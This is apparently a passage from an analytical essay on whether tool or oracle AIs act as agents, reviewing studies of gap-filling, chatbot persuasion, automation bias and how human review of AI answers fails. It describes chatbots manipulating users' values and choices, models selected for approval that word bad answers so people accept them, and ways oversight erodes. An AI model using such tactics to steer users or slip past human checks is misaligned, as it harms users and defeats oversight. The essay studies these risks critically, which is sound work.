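People do choose their questions, but a question usually contains only a small part of what the person wants. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes an experiment in which annotators were given complete instructions to convey through a chat interface. They conveyed the whole instruction only 34% of the time. Someone with a half-formed wish would presumably leave out more.

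The system has to fill in whatever the human leaves unspecified. In tests of early-2025 language models, *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that performance was 22.6% worse on average when the prompt left out a requirement. In 41.1% of cases, the models guessed the missing requirement and met it with at least 98% accuracy. They did much worse with requirements that applied only under certain conditions. Stronger models guessed more of the missing requirements, so today's models presumably do better.

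But the guesses depended on how developers had trained each model after its initial training on text. When a new version of a model came out, performance on the same prompts fell almost twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones. The new version filled the gaps differently, even though the prompt's writer still wanted the same thing. Something similar happened to Fall, who gave GPT-4 the goal of making money and got a business in eco-friendly products, although his goal didn't mention the environment.

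In an extreme example from *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Viliam_Bur describes a person who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and gets an answer that drives them to suicide. The answer gets rid of the disease at the lowest cost, which is all the person asked for. They didn't mention wanting to survive, because nobody thinks of saying that to a doctor.

In a less drastic case, a person asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease that a £40 course of tablets cures in 90% of patients and a £2,000 operation cures in 99%. The answer is the tablets if any good chance of a cure will do, but the operation if the person wants to be as sure as possible. An oracle that trades cost against the chance of a cure will recommend the tablets only if it values each extra percentage point at less than about £218, which is the extra £1,960 divided by 9. The person never named a price,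 so the price comes from the oracle's selection criterion.

The oracle could list both treatments, with their costs and cure rates, and leave the decision to the person. Karnofsky wanted his tool to do this. It helps a lot but doesn't remove the problem, because the oracle still has to decide whether to mention the pain, the scar, the three weeks off work and the clinic abroad that charges half as much. It could ask what matters to the person, but then it has to decide what to ask about.

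Even a complete statement of the goal wouldn't determine the answer. Yudkowsky pointed out that a route planner doesn't check every possible route. Some of the standard shortcuts guarantee only that the route will be within a certain factor of the best one, and which route the driver gets depends on the details of the algorithm. He expected the answers of any AI that solves hard problems to depend similarly on both the goal and the kinds of answer its methods can easily reach. This is a bias in Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's harmless sense, like the law-abiding friend's. Two route planners with the same goal may send a driver past different shops even though shops aren't part of that goal.

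A plan for reaching a human's goal seems unlikely to add goals of its own, but Armstrong found a possible exception. In *Tools versus agents*, he argued that almost any plan works better if a superintelligent AI oversees it. Plans that bring people back to the AI for more feedback would therefore rank higher, even if the AI had no preference about whether anyone used it again.

He is probably right about the ranking. After a mistake, asking the oracle every half hour kept the heated room closer to 20 °C than following a morning plan did, so an honest oracle might well recommend asking that often. The person then also wants access to the oracle, but as a means to a warm room. Access would count as a separate goal only if the oracle's advice kept people coming back when doing so didn't help them.

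### When the answer changes what the person wants

The defender also assumes that people know what they want before they ask. Many do, but some ask the oracle what to want. Someone who asks "Should I leave him?" isn't asking for the means to an end, unless the end is something as vague as a good life.

The largest study of such requests in real conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. The study counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The team analyzed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer website during a week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One Claude model discarded those where the issue couldn't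 arise, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a check against human raters, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of theirs.

A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the ratings are mostly for potential, meaning that the conversation could have distorted the person's beliefs, values or actions. The study also looked for signs that this had happened, such as expressions of regret. The severe rates below come from Anthropic's own summary.

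| Kind of distortion | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | The user leaves moral judgments to Claude systematically | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

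(Signs of distorted actions are slightly more common than severe potential because Sharma and colleagues looked for them in moderate cases too.)

These rates are low, and the defender's picture seems about right for most conversations. It fits much less well when people ask about their personal lives. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% in software development. Users asked Claude whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulative and what they should do, and they rarely pushed back on the answers. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

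Anthropic stresses that these people handed over their judgment voluntarily and that Claude went along with it rather than pushing them. One could argue that handing over a decision is itself a decision, and Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself. But a person who asks an oracle to judge their marriage has chosen only the topic. If they act on its verdict that the marriage has failed, the standard behind that verdict may have come from the oracle.

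Users' ratings of Claude support the same conclusion. In a separate sample, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. The approval rate fell well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but it stayed high when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they still believed it.

The study can't show what these people would have done without Claude. It probably misses a lot of regret, since someone whose message ended a relationship may not go back to tell Claude. The AI raters also made mistakes. Experiments can show what people would have done without an AI's advice, but only for much smaller decisions.

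In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wanted to stay. Before writing about their second dilemma, most participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to help people think and never to recommend anything. A control group instead read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma.

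Although the chatbot was meant to stay out of the decision, people who had chatted with it moved towards personal values such as achievement, and away from social ones such as caring for others, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale compared with the control group. The difference had almost gone by the third dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI. Rahman and colleagues didn't score which option people recommended, so the shift may not have changed any of the advice.

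The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, then discuss some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. The high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later, while the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed, and participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing.

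Persuasion may not explain the change in ratings, because the persuasive chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate something twice. The neutral condition might not have shown a similar drift, since its acts started at about 5.5 on average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. If they're right, the goals in this experiment came from the human who wrote the chatbot's instructions, not the one talking to it. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas thought developers might insert this kind of ulterior motive.

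However, people don't adopt every aim a chatbot promotes. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) gave 336 participants the same accurate facts about US defense spending, framed in terms of either pacifism or saving public money. Participants moved in the intended direction when the frame fitted their values, but tended to move the opposite way when it didn't. This gives some support to the view that the goals still come from the human, although a chatbot that knew its user well could choose the frame that fits.

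### Swapping the users and the systems

If both the person and the oracle can influence the result, one way to tell whose aim it serves is to replace only the person, then only the oracle, and see what changes each time.

Suppose Ana wants a lower food bill and Ben wants to lose weight quickly. Each asks an oracle for diet advice, says what it's for, and follows it faithfully for eight weeks. They could use a truth oracle, like the one the town council could consult, or a retention oracle, whose developers tried many versions and kept the one that people went on using longest. The results here are invented:

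| | Truth oracle | Retention oracle |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana** (lower food bill) | Saves £20 a week, loses 1 kg, asks 4 questions | Saves £9 a week, loses no weight, asks 40 questions |
| **Ben** (quick weight loss) | Saves £2 a week, loses 6 kg, asks 5 questions | Saves £1 a week, loses 2 kg, asks 43 questions |

When Ben replaces Ana as the truth oracle's user, the result changes from a large saving to a large weight loss, while the number of questions stays almost the same. The result depends on the user's aim, as the defender says it should.

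With the retention oracle, Ana still saves more money than Ben and Ben still loses more weight than Ana, so their goals still affect the results. But each gets less than half of what they would have got from the truth oracle, and asks at least eight times as many questions. Perhaps the retention oracle gives them one meal at a time, where the truth oracle gives a shopping list for the month, in which case every answer could still be true. Ana and Ben both ask many questions even though their goals differ, so that part of the result reflects the criterion the developers used to select the oracle.

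The smaller savings and weight loss alone wouldn't prove much, because an incompetent oracle would also give poor results. The better evidence is that something neither of them asked for has gone up for both, at the expense of what they did ask for. The table also doesn't show that the retention oracle forecasts how often people will come back. It might just tend to give short answers, a tendency that survived selection because short answers bring people back. The test identifies the aim that the result serves, but that aim could belong to the oracle or to the process that produced it.

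A recent experiment comes fairly close to a real swap test, and its result favors the defender. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated ChatGPT more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet donations averaged £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences weren't statistically significant. What people had intended to give before the conversation very strongly predicted what they gave.

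ChatGPT's advice also changed to suit the user. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly to decide, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations with users where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Users may therefore have kept their own aims partly because ChatGPT was so agreeable, a trait that training on approval would tend to produce.

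The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of a few pounds. It was also an easy case for someone defending the view that the goals still come from the human, because people were choosing a single number and had already stated a preference, so the adviser had little to decide. An oracle has much more to decide when someone asks how to get rid of a disease or whether to leave a partner.

Swap tests can also miss an influence that all the oracles share. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people's values in much the same direction, so only swapping one chatbot for another would have suggested that they made no difference. The effect showed up because there was also a group that didn't chat. If all the available oracles fill a gap in the same way, they have to be compared with something else, such as a human adviser or no advice.

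### Human advisers fill gaps too

The defender's best reply is that none of this is special to AI. A couple who ask an architect for a three-bedroom house don't specify the ceiling height or where the sockets go. The architect decides those things, and may also talk them out of the south-facing kitchen they wanted. We still think of the couple as the ones having a house built. If filling gaps and changing minds were enough to make a client a mere actuator, the same would be true of almost everyone who takes professional advice.

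This is a good reply, but it works only if the oracle fills gaps the way a good adviser does. An architect is supposed to put the sockets where the couple would want them. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas note that for coaches and therapists, doing the job well often means setting aside their own goals and working for what the client wants.

Institutions help keep advisers to the goals of the people they advise. Sharma and colleagues use the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about their illness. This gives the doctor a lot of potential to disempower patients, and the medical profession responds with long ethical training and a strong principle of patient autonomy. An oracle that fills gaps according to what its user would want, and asks when it can't tell, is also an adviser, and the user is still the one who acts.

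The same goes for changes of mind. If the couple give up the south-facing kitchen because the architect has shown them how hot it would get in July, the new plan is still theirs. If the architect instead praised a north-facing kitchen because it was less work to draw, they might be just as happy with it, but they would probably want the old kitchen back if they learned the reason. Roughly, a user's new goal is their own if they would keep it after learning why the oracle's answer led them to it. By this standard, people who regretted sending Claude's messages weren't pursuing their own goals, or not entirely.

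The comparison is weaker on scale. An architect who prefers small windows will affect a few dozen houses, and the next client can hire someone else. A popular AI model may settle a choice that users leave open in the same way for millions of people, and its competitors may settle it that way too. Each user could have as much control as the architect's client, even though the choices they left open were all made the same way.

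The retention oracle is more like a stockbroker who earns a commission on every trade and recommends trades the client doesn't need. The client chose to invest and bought the shares, but the broker also had an aim and used the client's orders to achieve it. So an adviser can be more than an instrument even when the client is clearly an agent with a goal of their own.

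## Whether human judgment screens out bad answers

Under premise 3 of the argument, someone who reliably follows an oracle's answers carries its outputs into effect. A defender of oracles can reply that few people are so reliable, because they use their own judgment before they act. Unlike a motor, which turns whenever the current comes on, a person can think about an answer and reject it, just as the stockbroker's client could have refused any of the trades.

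This reply might show that bad answers get stopped, that the person decides what happens, or that the oracle isn't an agent, but these are separate claims. A person can decide whether to act on each answer and still miss the bad ones, just as a nightclub doorman decides who enters but lets in under-18s with convincing fake IDs. Nor does stopping a bad answer show that the oracle isn't an agent, since a teenager who is turned away was still trying to get in.

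A user's refusal to carry out some answers can't show that an oracle isn't an agent, because it doesn't change how the oracle picked them. A better question is whether users stop bad answers, and part of that can be answered by counting.

### Counting the bad answers that get through

Suppose an oracle gives someone 1,000 answers, and 20 are bad, meaning the person would be worse off acting on them than ignoring them. A person who catches 60% of the bad answers still carries out 8 of them, while one who catches 10% carries out 18.

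If the careful person and the careless one both act on all the good answers, the careful one follows 98.8% of the oracle's answers and the careless one follows 99.8%. So overall compliance is a poor measure of how well someone is checking.

Whether missing 8 of 20 bad answers is tolerable depends on how much harm each one does. Eight bad restaurant recommendations don't matter much, but AI safety researchers worry about answers that could do irreversible damage, where missing even one is too many. If each catch is independent of the others, a person who catches 60% of bad answers has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of catching all 20. Someone who catches 99% still has an 18% chance of missing at least one.

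A high catch rate doesn't prove good judgment either. Anyone can catch every bad answer by rejecting all 1,000, and someone who tosses a coin each time will reject about 10 bad answers and 490 good ones. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky said he had thought a lot about what is gained when a human "approves a suggestion" from an AI, but hadn't got far in stating it precisely. Comparing how often the person rejects bad answers with how often they reject good ones is at least a start toward measuring that gain.

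### Bad answers that people accept

The share of bad answers a person catches depends partly on which ones they see. Suppose the oracle could word each of its 20 bad answers in five ways, and the person would catch those versions 90%, 80%, 70%, 50% and 10% of the time. An oracle that picks a version at random would get 8 bad answers past them on average, while one that always picks the version they are most likely to accept would get 18 past them. The same person, reading just as carefully, would catch 60% of the bad answers in the first case and 10% in the second.

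This can happen without the oracle planning it, if developers keep whichever model has the most answers accepted, or train a model on users' approval. People will probably accept a good answer more often than a bad one when the oracle could give either. Selecting for acceptance may well reduce the number of bad answers, then, but those that remain will be the ones people don't notice.

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were much less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when its justification was poor. Judging answers by their justifications is a sensible way to screen an oracle that argues badly when it is wrong. It is less useful if developers have selected the oracle for getting its answers accepted, because such an oracle will tend to give good-sounding reasons for its bad answers too.

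Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested how well people resist advice meant to persuade them. Participants in an online experiment set up a savings plan and chose between two providers of the same index fund. One provider charged more for each purchase, and the other charged a higher management fee. Given the amount a participant was investing, one provider was certain to pay out more, but it was hard to tell which. Of the 300 people who received no advice, 63.7% chose the better provider.

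Others first talked to a chatbot that the researchers had told to promote a randomly chosen provider. Each group had roughly 300 people. When the chatbot promoted the better provider, 87.2% of people chose it, compared with only 34.4% when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The same model found the better provider in 99% of 1,000 test cases when the researchers asked it neutrally, so it wasn't promoting the worse one by mistake.

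Telling people about a conflict of interest made no significant difference to their choices, although Greubel and colleagues had expected it to make them more suspicious. Another group was told that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank's payment depended on which provider they chose. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, 35.2% of this group chose the better one. Human amateurs who earned a commission for promoting the worse provider were less effective than the chatbot, and 48.8% of their clients still chose the better one. Among clients of a small group of professional financial advisers, 38.4% did.

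These investors had a free choice, a financial reason to choose well and, in the bank version, a warning. But they would have rejected the worse provider more often if they had never talked to the chatbot.

### Having a veto and choosing the options

Even a person who never accepts a harmful answer may have less control than they think. Suppose a family asks an oracle to suggest a holiday, and will accept any that they'd enjoy more than staying at home. On a scale where staying at home is worth 0 to them, the ten available holidays are worth −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9. The oracle's developers selected it for the commission it earns, and the holiday worth 1 earns the highest commission, so the oracle suggests that one. The family accepts and has a slightly better time than they would have had at home.

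The family's power to veto the suggestion protected them from the three worst holidays, but the oracle could get them to accept any of the other seven, and it chose among those. Picking one of seven is about 2.8 bits of selection, while a yes or no is at most one bit. If the family says yes to nine suggestions out of ten, their replies average less than half a bit each.

The family could refuse and ask for something better, but they'd need a reason to think something better exists. They could ask for a list of options, as Karnofsky wanted, but the oracle would decide what goes on the list. They can judge a holiday only by what the oracle tells them about it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites Armstrong for the point that a summary may leave out the drawback that matters most to people, or present the plan in the most attractive light.

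So the claim that the person decides is true only in a limited sense. Nothing happens without the family's agreement, but which holiday they take depends much more on the oracle's choice than on theirs. They could regain most of the control by making their own shortlist first and asking the oracle to find problems with it.

### When checking works

Checking works best when an answer is much easier to verify than to find. If an oracle gives you the two prime factors of a huge number, you can check the answer by multiplying them. According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Bostrom noted that people could easily check an oracle's answers to some problems like this, and could verify a random sample of other answers with more effort.

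Checking a random sample of answers stops few bad ones by itself. If 20 of an oracle's 1,000 answers are bad, experts who thoroughly examine a random 100 will find about 2 of the bad ones, and the other 18 will be carried out. But the experts have about an 88% chance of finding at least one, which would be a good reason to check the rest.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that makes its own answers easier to check. A California court can rule for a creditor by default when the person sued over a debt doesn't respond, but it must first confirm that the paperwork meets legal requirements. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, and the cases in the study averaged about 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues re-examined 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor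 and found that it should have refused outright in 4% of them.

One AI assistant recommends whether a case meets each requirement and highlights the supporting passages in the original documents. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The gains were largest where the students would otherwise have had to search many pages.

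A student can read a highlighted passage and see whether it supports the AI's recommendation, but an explanation of the AI's reasoning doesn't allow the same kind of check. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

Medicine has a similar contrast. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes a trial with 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening program. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. In another trial, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

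Sánchez suggests the effort of checking might explain the difference. A radiologist can look at the part of the image the AI has flagged, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trials didn't test this explanation, though *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, also reports that people defer to an AI more as its answers get harder to verify.

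Humans may be unable to check the full reasoning behind some answers, such as Deep Blue's advice to move a pawn. Yudkowsky's other example is an oracle that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, when no human can confirm that the protein will fold as the oracle says. Researchers could make the protein and test it, but that would take a long time, and they'd find only the effects they tested for.

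The human could also ask a second AI, which helps if the two AIs are unlikely to make the same mistake. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining the independent judgments of people and AIs makes them more accurate. But agreement between AIs can mislead. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from AIs. AI advice led them to abandon a correct answer only 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed on a wrong one.

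### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, even when it's wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation, long before chatbots. To measure it, they deliberately give people wrong advice and count how many follow it.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked how much the ball costs, many people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

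In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set it up to give the right answer to some puzzles and to argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to others. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning without evaluating it.

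Answers to puzzles like the bat and ball are very easy to check. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, which is more than the $1.10 total given in the puzzle. But even when an answer is this easy to check, people will only catch a mistake if they bother to check it.

More time doesn't guarantee that people will reject wrong advice. In a second experiment, with 485 people, half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those with no limit. Combining rewards with feedback worked much better. In a third experiment, with 450 people, half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% for the others, and they also followed more of the right advice. The experiment doesn't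 show whether the money or the feedback made the difference.

Two other experiments measured how often people reject correct advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people an AI's top two answers to questions on which the AI had low confidence. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting an AI's advice.

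The table applies the rejection rates from these experiments to the oracle with 980 good answers and 20 bad ones.

| Experiment | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Bad answers carried out, of 20 | Good answers rejected, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 20% | 7% | 16 | 72 |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 20% | 12% | 16 | 122 |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 42% | 8% | 12 | 76 |
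| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | 39% | 23% | 12 | 225 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, one presentation | 44% | 32% | 11 | 316 |
| The same, another presentation | 35% | 23% | 13 | 221 |

People reject wrong advice more often than right advice in every row, so human judgment helps somewhat. But most bad answers still get through, and people reject between 9 and 36 good answers for each bad one they stop. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, about two thirds of the advice people rejected was correct. Changing how the advice was presented changed how often people accepted it, but not how well they could tell right from wrong.

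People who reject a wrong answer may still not find the right one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly only 28.9% of the time.

Rates from an experiment may not hold in ordinary life. About half the advice in Shaw and Nave's experiments was wrong, and people who get one bad answer in 50 might be less watchful than people who get one in two. But people might also take more care over a mortgage than over a puzzle. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw describes the experiments as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI.

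### Doctors with wrong advice

Expertise helps people resist wrong advice to some extent. Sánchez describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that the least experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

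Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others.

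Only half of their cases contained errors, so the drop in that half was presumably about twice as large. Even so, the doctors must have caught some of the errors or reasoned well despite them. The trial also had no group of untrained doctors, so the course may have helped.

People without medical training can also have trouble with good advice. The University of Oxford (2026) describes a randomized trial in which nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios online and tried to identify the condition and decide what to do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports that those with a chatbot did no better than a control group who used more traditional tools. The chatbots often mixed good recommendations with poor ones, and people struggled to tell them apart.

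Sánchez mentions an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. So the problem may be how people take advice in general, though it matters more when an oracle advises millions of people.

### Losing the skill to check

People often need to be able to do some of the work themselves to catch a bad answer, and they may get worse at it if an AI usually does it for them. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies at four centers in Poland, where doctors had begun using an AI that flags possible growths. The study compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures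 before and 22.4% of 648 after.

If the fall is real, it's large for three months. But Sánchez points out that the study had no randomized control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. The study also can't show whether a loss of skill would last. The researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection without AI, as HMP Global Learning Network reported.

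Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think this is a general problem with human oversight of AI. They argue that long use of AI systems weakens the abilities an overseer needs, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their main concern is AI agents that repeatedly ask for permission to continue. Users approve so many requests that they stop paying attention to them, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

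They also warn that poor oversight can feed back into training. If developers treat every approval as a sign of a good answer, an inattentive user's approvals will train the next version to give more answers like the bad ones the user missed. The catch rate could then fall both because the person is checking less and because the bad answers have become harder to spot.

Someone who carries out an oracle's answers by hand has to read each one and might notice a problem halfway through, whereas someone who approves an agent's requests can approve them without reading them. Jackson Greathouse Fall couldn't have bought a domain name for GPT-4 without seeing the name and the price. But that advantage disappears if people find carrying out answers tedious and get a program to do it.

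### Why people drop out of the loop

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that people will often remove the human step because it is slow and, as AIs improve, adds less and less. If a human takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can at most double the speed of the process. In high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, a firm that waited for human approval would lose to one that didn't.

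His best example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, players increasingly left the moves to the computer but still improved the results by choosing among its suggestions, and they no longer had to be grandmasters to do this. Around 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes that the opposing computer could exploit, including clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly help by preparing openings in advance.

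The earlier arithmetic shows why this happens. With rewards and feedback, the people in Shaw and Nave's experiment would stop about 8 of the 20 bad answers and reject 76 good ones. Having them review answers is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least nine times as much harm as a good one does good. If the oracle improved until only 2 answers in 1,000 were bad, the same people would stop fewer than one of them and reject 78 good answers. Their review would then be worthwhile only if a bad answer did about 92 times as much harm as a good one does good.

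A bad chess move loses one game at most, so chess players had little reason to keep a human in charge of the moves. A wrong drug dose can kill someone, so a hospital might reasonably keep a doctor who stops one in 1,000 wrong doses. The arithmetic also leaves out that the person may be able to reconsider an answer they rejected, which would make their mistakes less harmful.

Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) says deferring to an AI may be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where the AI is more accurate. Yudkowsky gives everyday examples of software that acts without asking anyone, such as a car that adjusts its fuel mix without waiting for the driver to agree. He says human advice usually adds too little to be worth seeking.

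This pressure is a problem for anyone who relies on human refusal as a permanent safeguard. It matters less to whether an oracle whose answers a human carries out is an agent, because a system that acts without human approval is no longer an oracle.

### Rules that keep a person in place

Gwern admits that regulation and fear of very bad outcomes may slow or stop the move to systems that act alone, though he thinks the pressure to build them will always be there. Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act already requires human oversight as one of its main protections against high-risk AI. The people overseeing a system must be able to override or disregard its output, and must watch for their own automation bias. The Los Angeles assistant likewise leaves the final decision to staff attorneys and judges.

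Liability can give people a reason to check an AI's answers. But Sánchez argues that it currently gives doctors reasons both to follow and to reject an AI's recommendation, because they may be liable for following a wrong one or for rejecting a correct one. By September 2026, the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England had received its first claims that named the use of AI as a possible factor.

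If courts were much harsher on doctors who rejected good advice than on those who followed bad advice, doctors would have a good reason to do whatever the AI recommended, which would make them more like actuators. Court cases also provide much slower feedback than Shaw and Nave's experiment, in which people learned within seconds whether they were right. A doctor might not find out for years.

Requiring a human signature doesn't ensure that the human exercises judgment. Gwern says operational pressure has slowly been turning the people who oversee American military drones into rubber stamps, even though the Pentagon insisted it would keep a human involved in the decision.

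Better rules might help people check answers well. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating overseers before they get tired, teaching them to recognize fatigue, and designing systems that slow people down at important moments. Sánchez suggests that hospitals could monitor how often doctors disagree with an AI and test how well they do without it, though nobody has yet shown that this improves safety.

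An employer could also mix deliberately bad answers in with the real ones, in a setting where nobody would act on them. This would directly measure how often people catch bad answers, because the planted ones would be known to be wrong. But an oracle's own bad answers might be harder to spot than the planted ones, especially if its developers had selected it for giving answers that people accept.

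### Would they have done it anyway?

In most of these experiments, researchers counted how often people's decisions matched the advice, which doesn't show how much the advice influenced them. If an oracle advises someone to take an umbrella and they would have taken one anyway, their decision matches the advice, but they aren't acting as the oracle's actuator.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, one of the largest studies of real-life compliance, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, careers or relationships, and 75.6% of these said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62% said so.

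But 59.5% of a control group that had talked to the chatbot about hobbies and interests also said they had followed its advice. Some of the advice was probably easy to follow, or something people were already planning to do. The researchers also relied on self-reports and filtered out harmful advice before anyone saw it. The study therefore shows that people are willing to act on ordinary advice, but not how many would act on bad advice.

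Shaw and Nave's figures have a related problem. People who worked alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and many of them presumably gave the same tempting answers that the chatbot recommended. Some of those who "followed" wrong advice would have made the same mistake without it. The change in accuracy is better evidence of influence: people were right 45.8% of the time on their own, 71.0% when the chatbot was set up to be right, and 31.5% when it was set up to be wrong. (These averages include the puzzles on which they didn't consult it.)

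To find out how much an answer determines what people do, researchers need to change the answer and see whether people's actions change with it. Greubel and colleagues did this when they chose at random which provider the chatbot would promote. The formula for the joint policy then gives an estimate of c, the investors' compliance. If D is the probability that those who don't follow the chatbot pick the better provider, the share who choose it when the chatbot promotes it is

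c + (1 − c)D = 0.872

and when it promotes the worse one, the share who choose the better one is

(1 − c)D = 0.344

Subtracting gives c = 0.528, and D is about 0.73. So the results look as if 53% of the investors obeyed the chatbot and the other 47% decided for themselves. The 53% is well below the 87% who chose the better provider when the chatbot promoted it. For the human amateurs, the same calculation gives 31%.

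With compliance at 53%, the average person in this experiment was not just an actuator. But premise 3 is about someone who reliably follows an oracle's answers, and an average can't rule out such people. Fall promised to do everything GPT-4 said. Others may come close to that after a year of good advice, an effect that a single conversation can't measure.

A compliance rate also cannot show whether the oracle chose its answers for their effects, as premise 4 requires. Shaw and Nave decided whether the chatbot in their experiments would be right or wrong on each puzzle. People might have followed it just as often if it had been pursuing a goal of its own.

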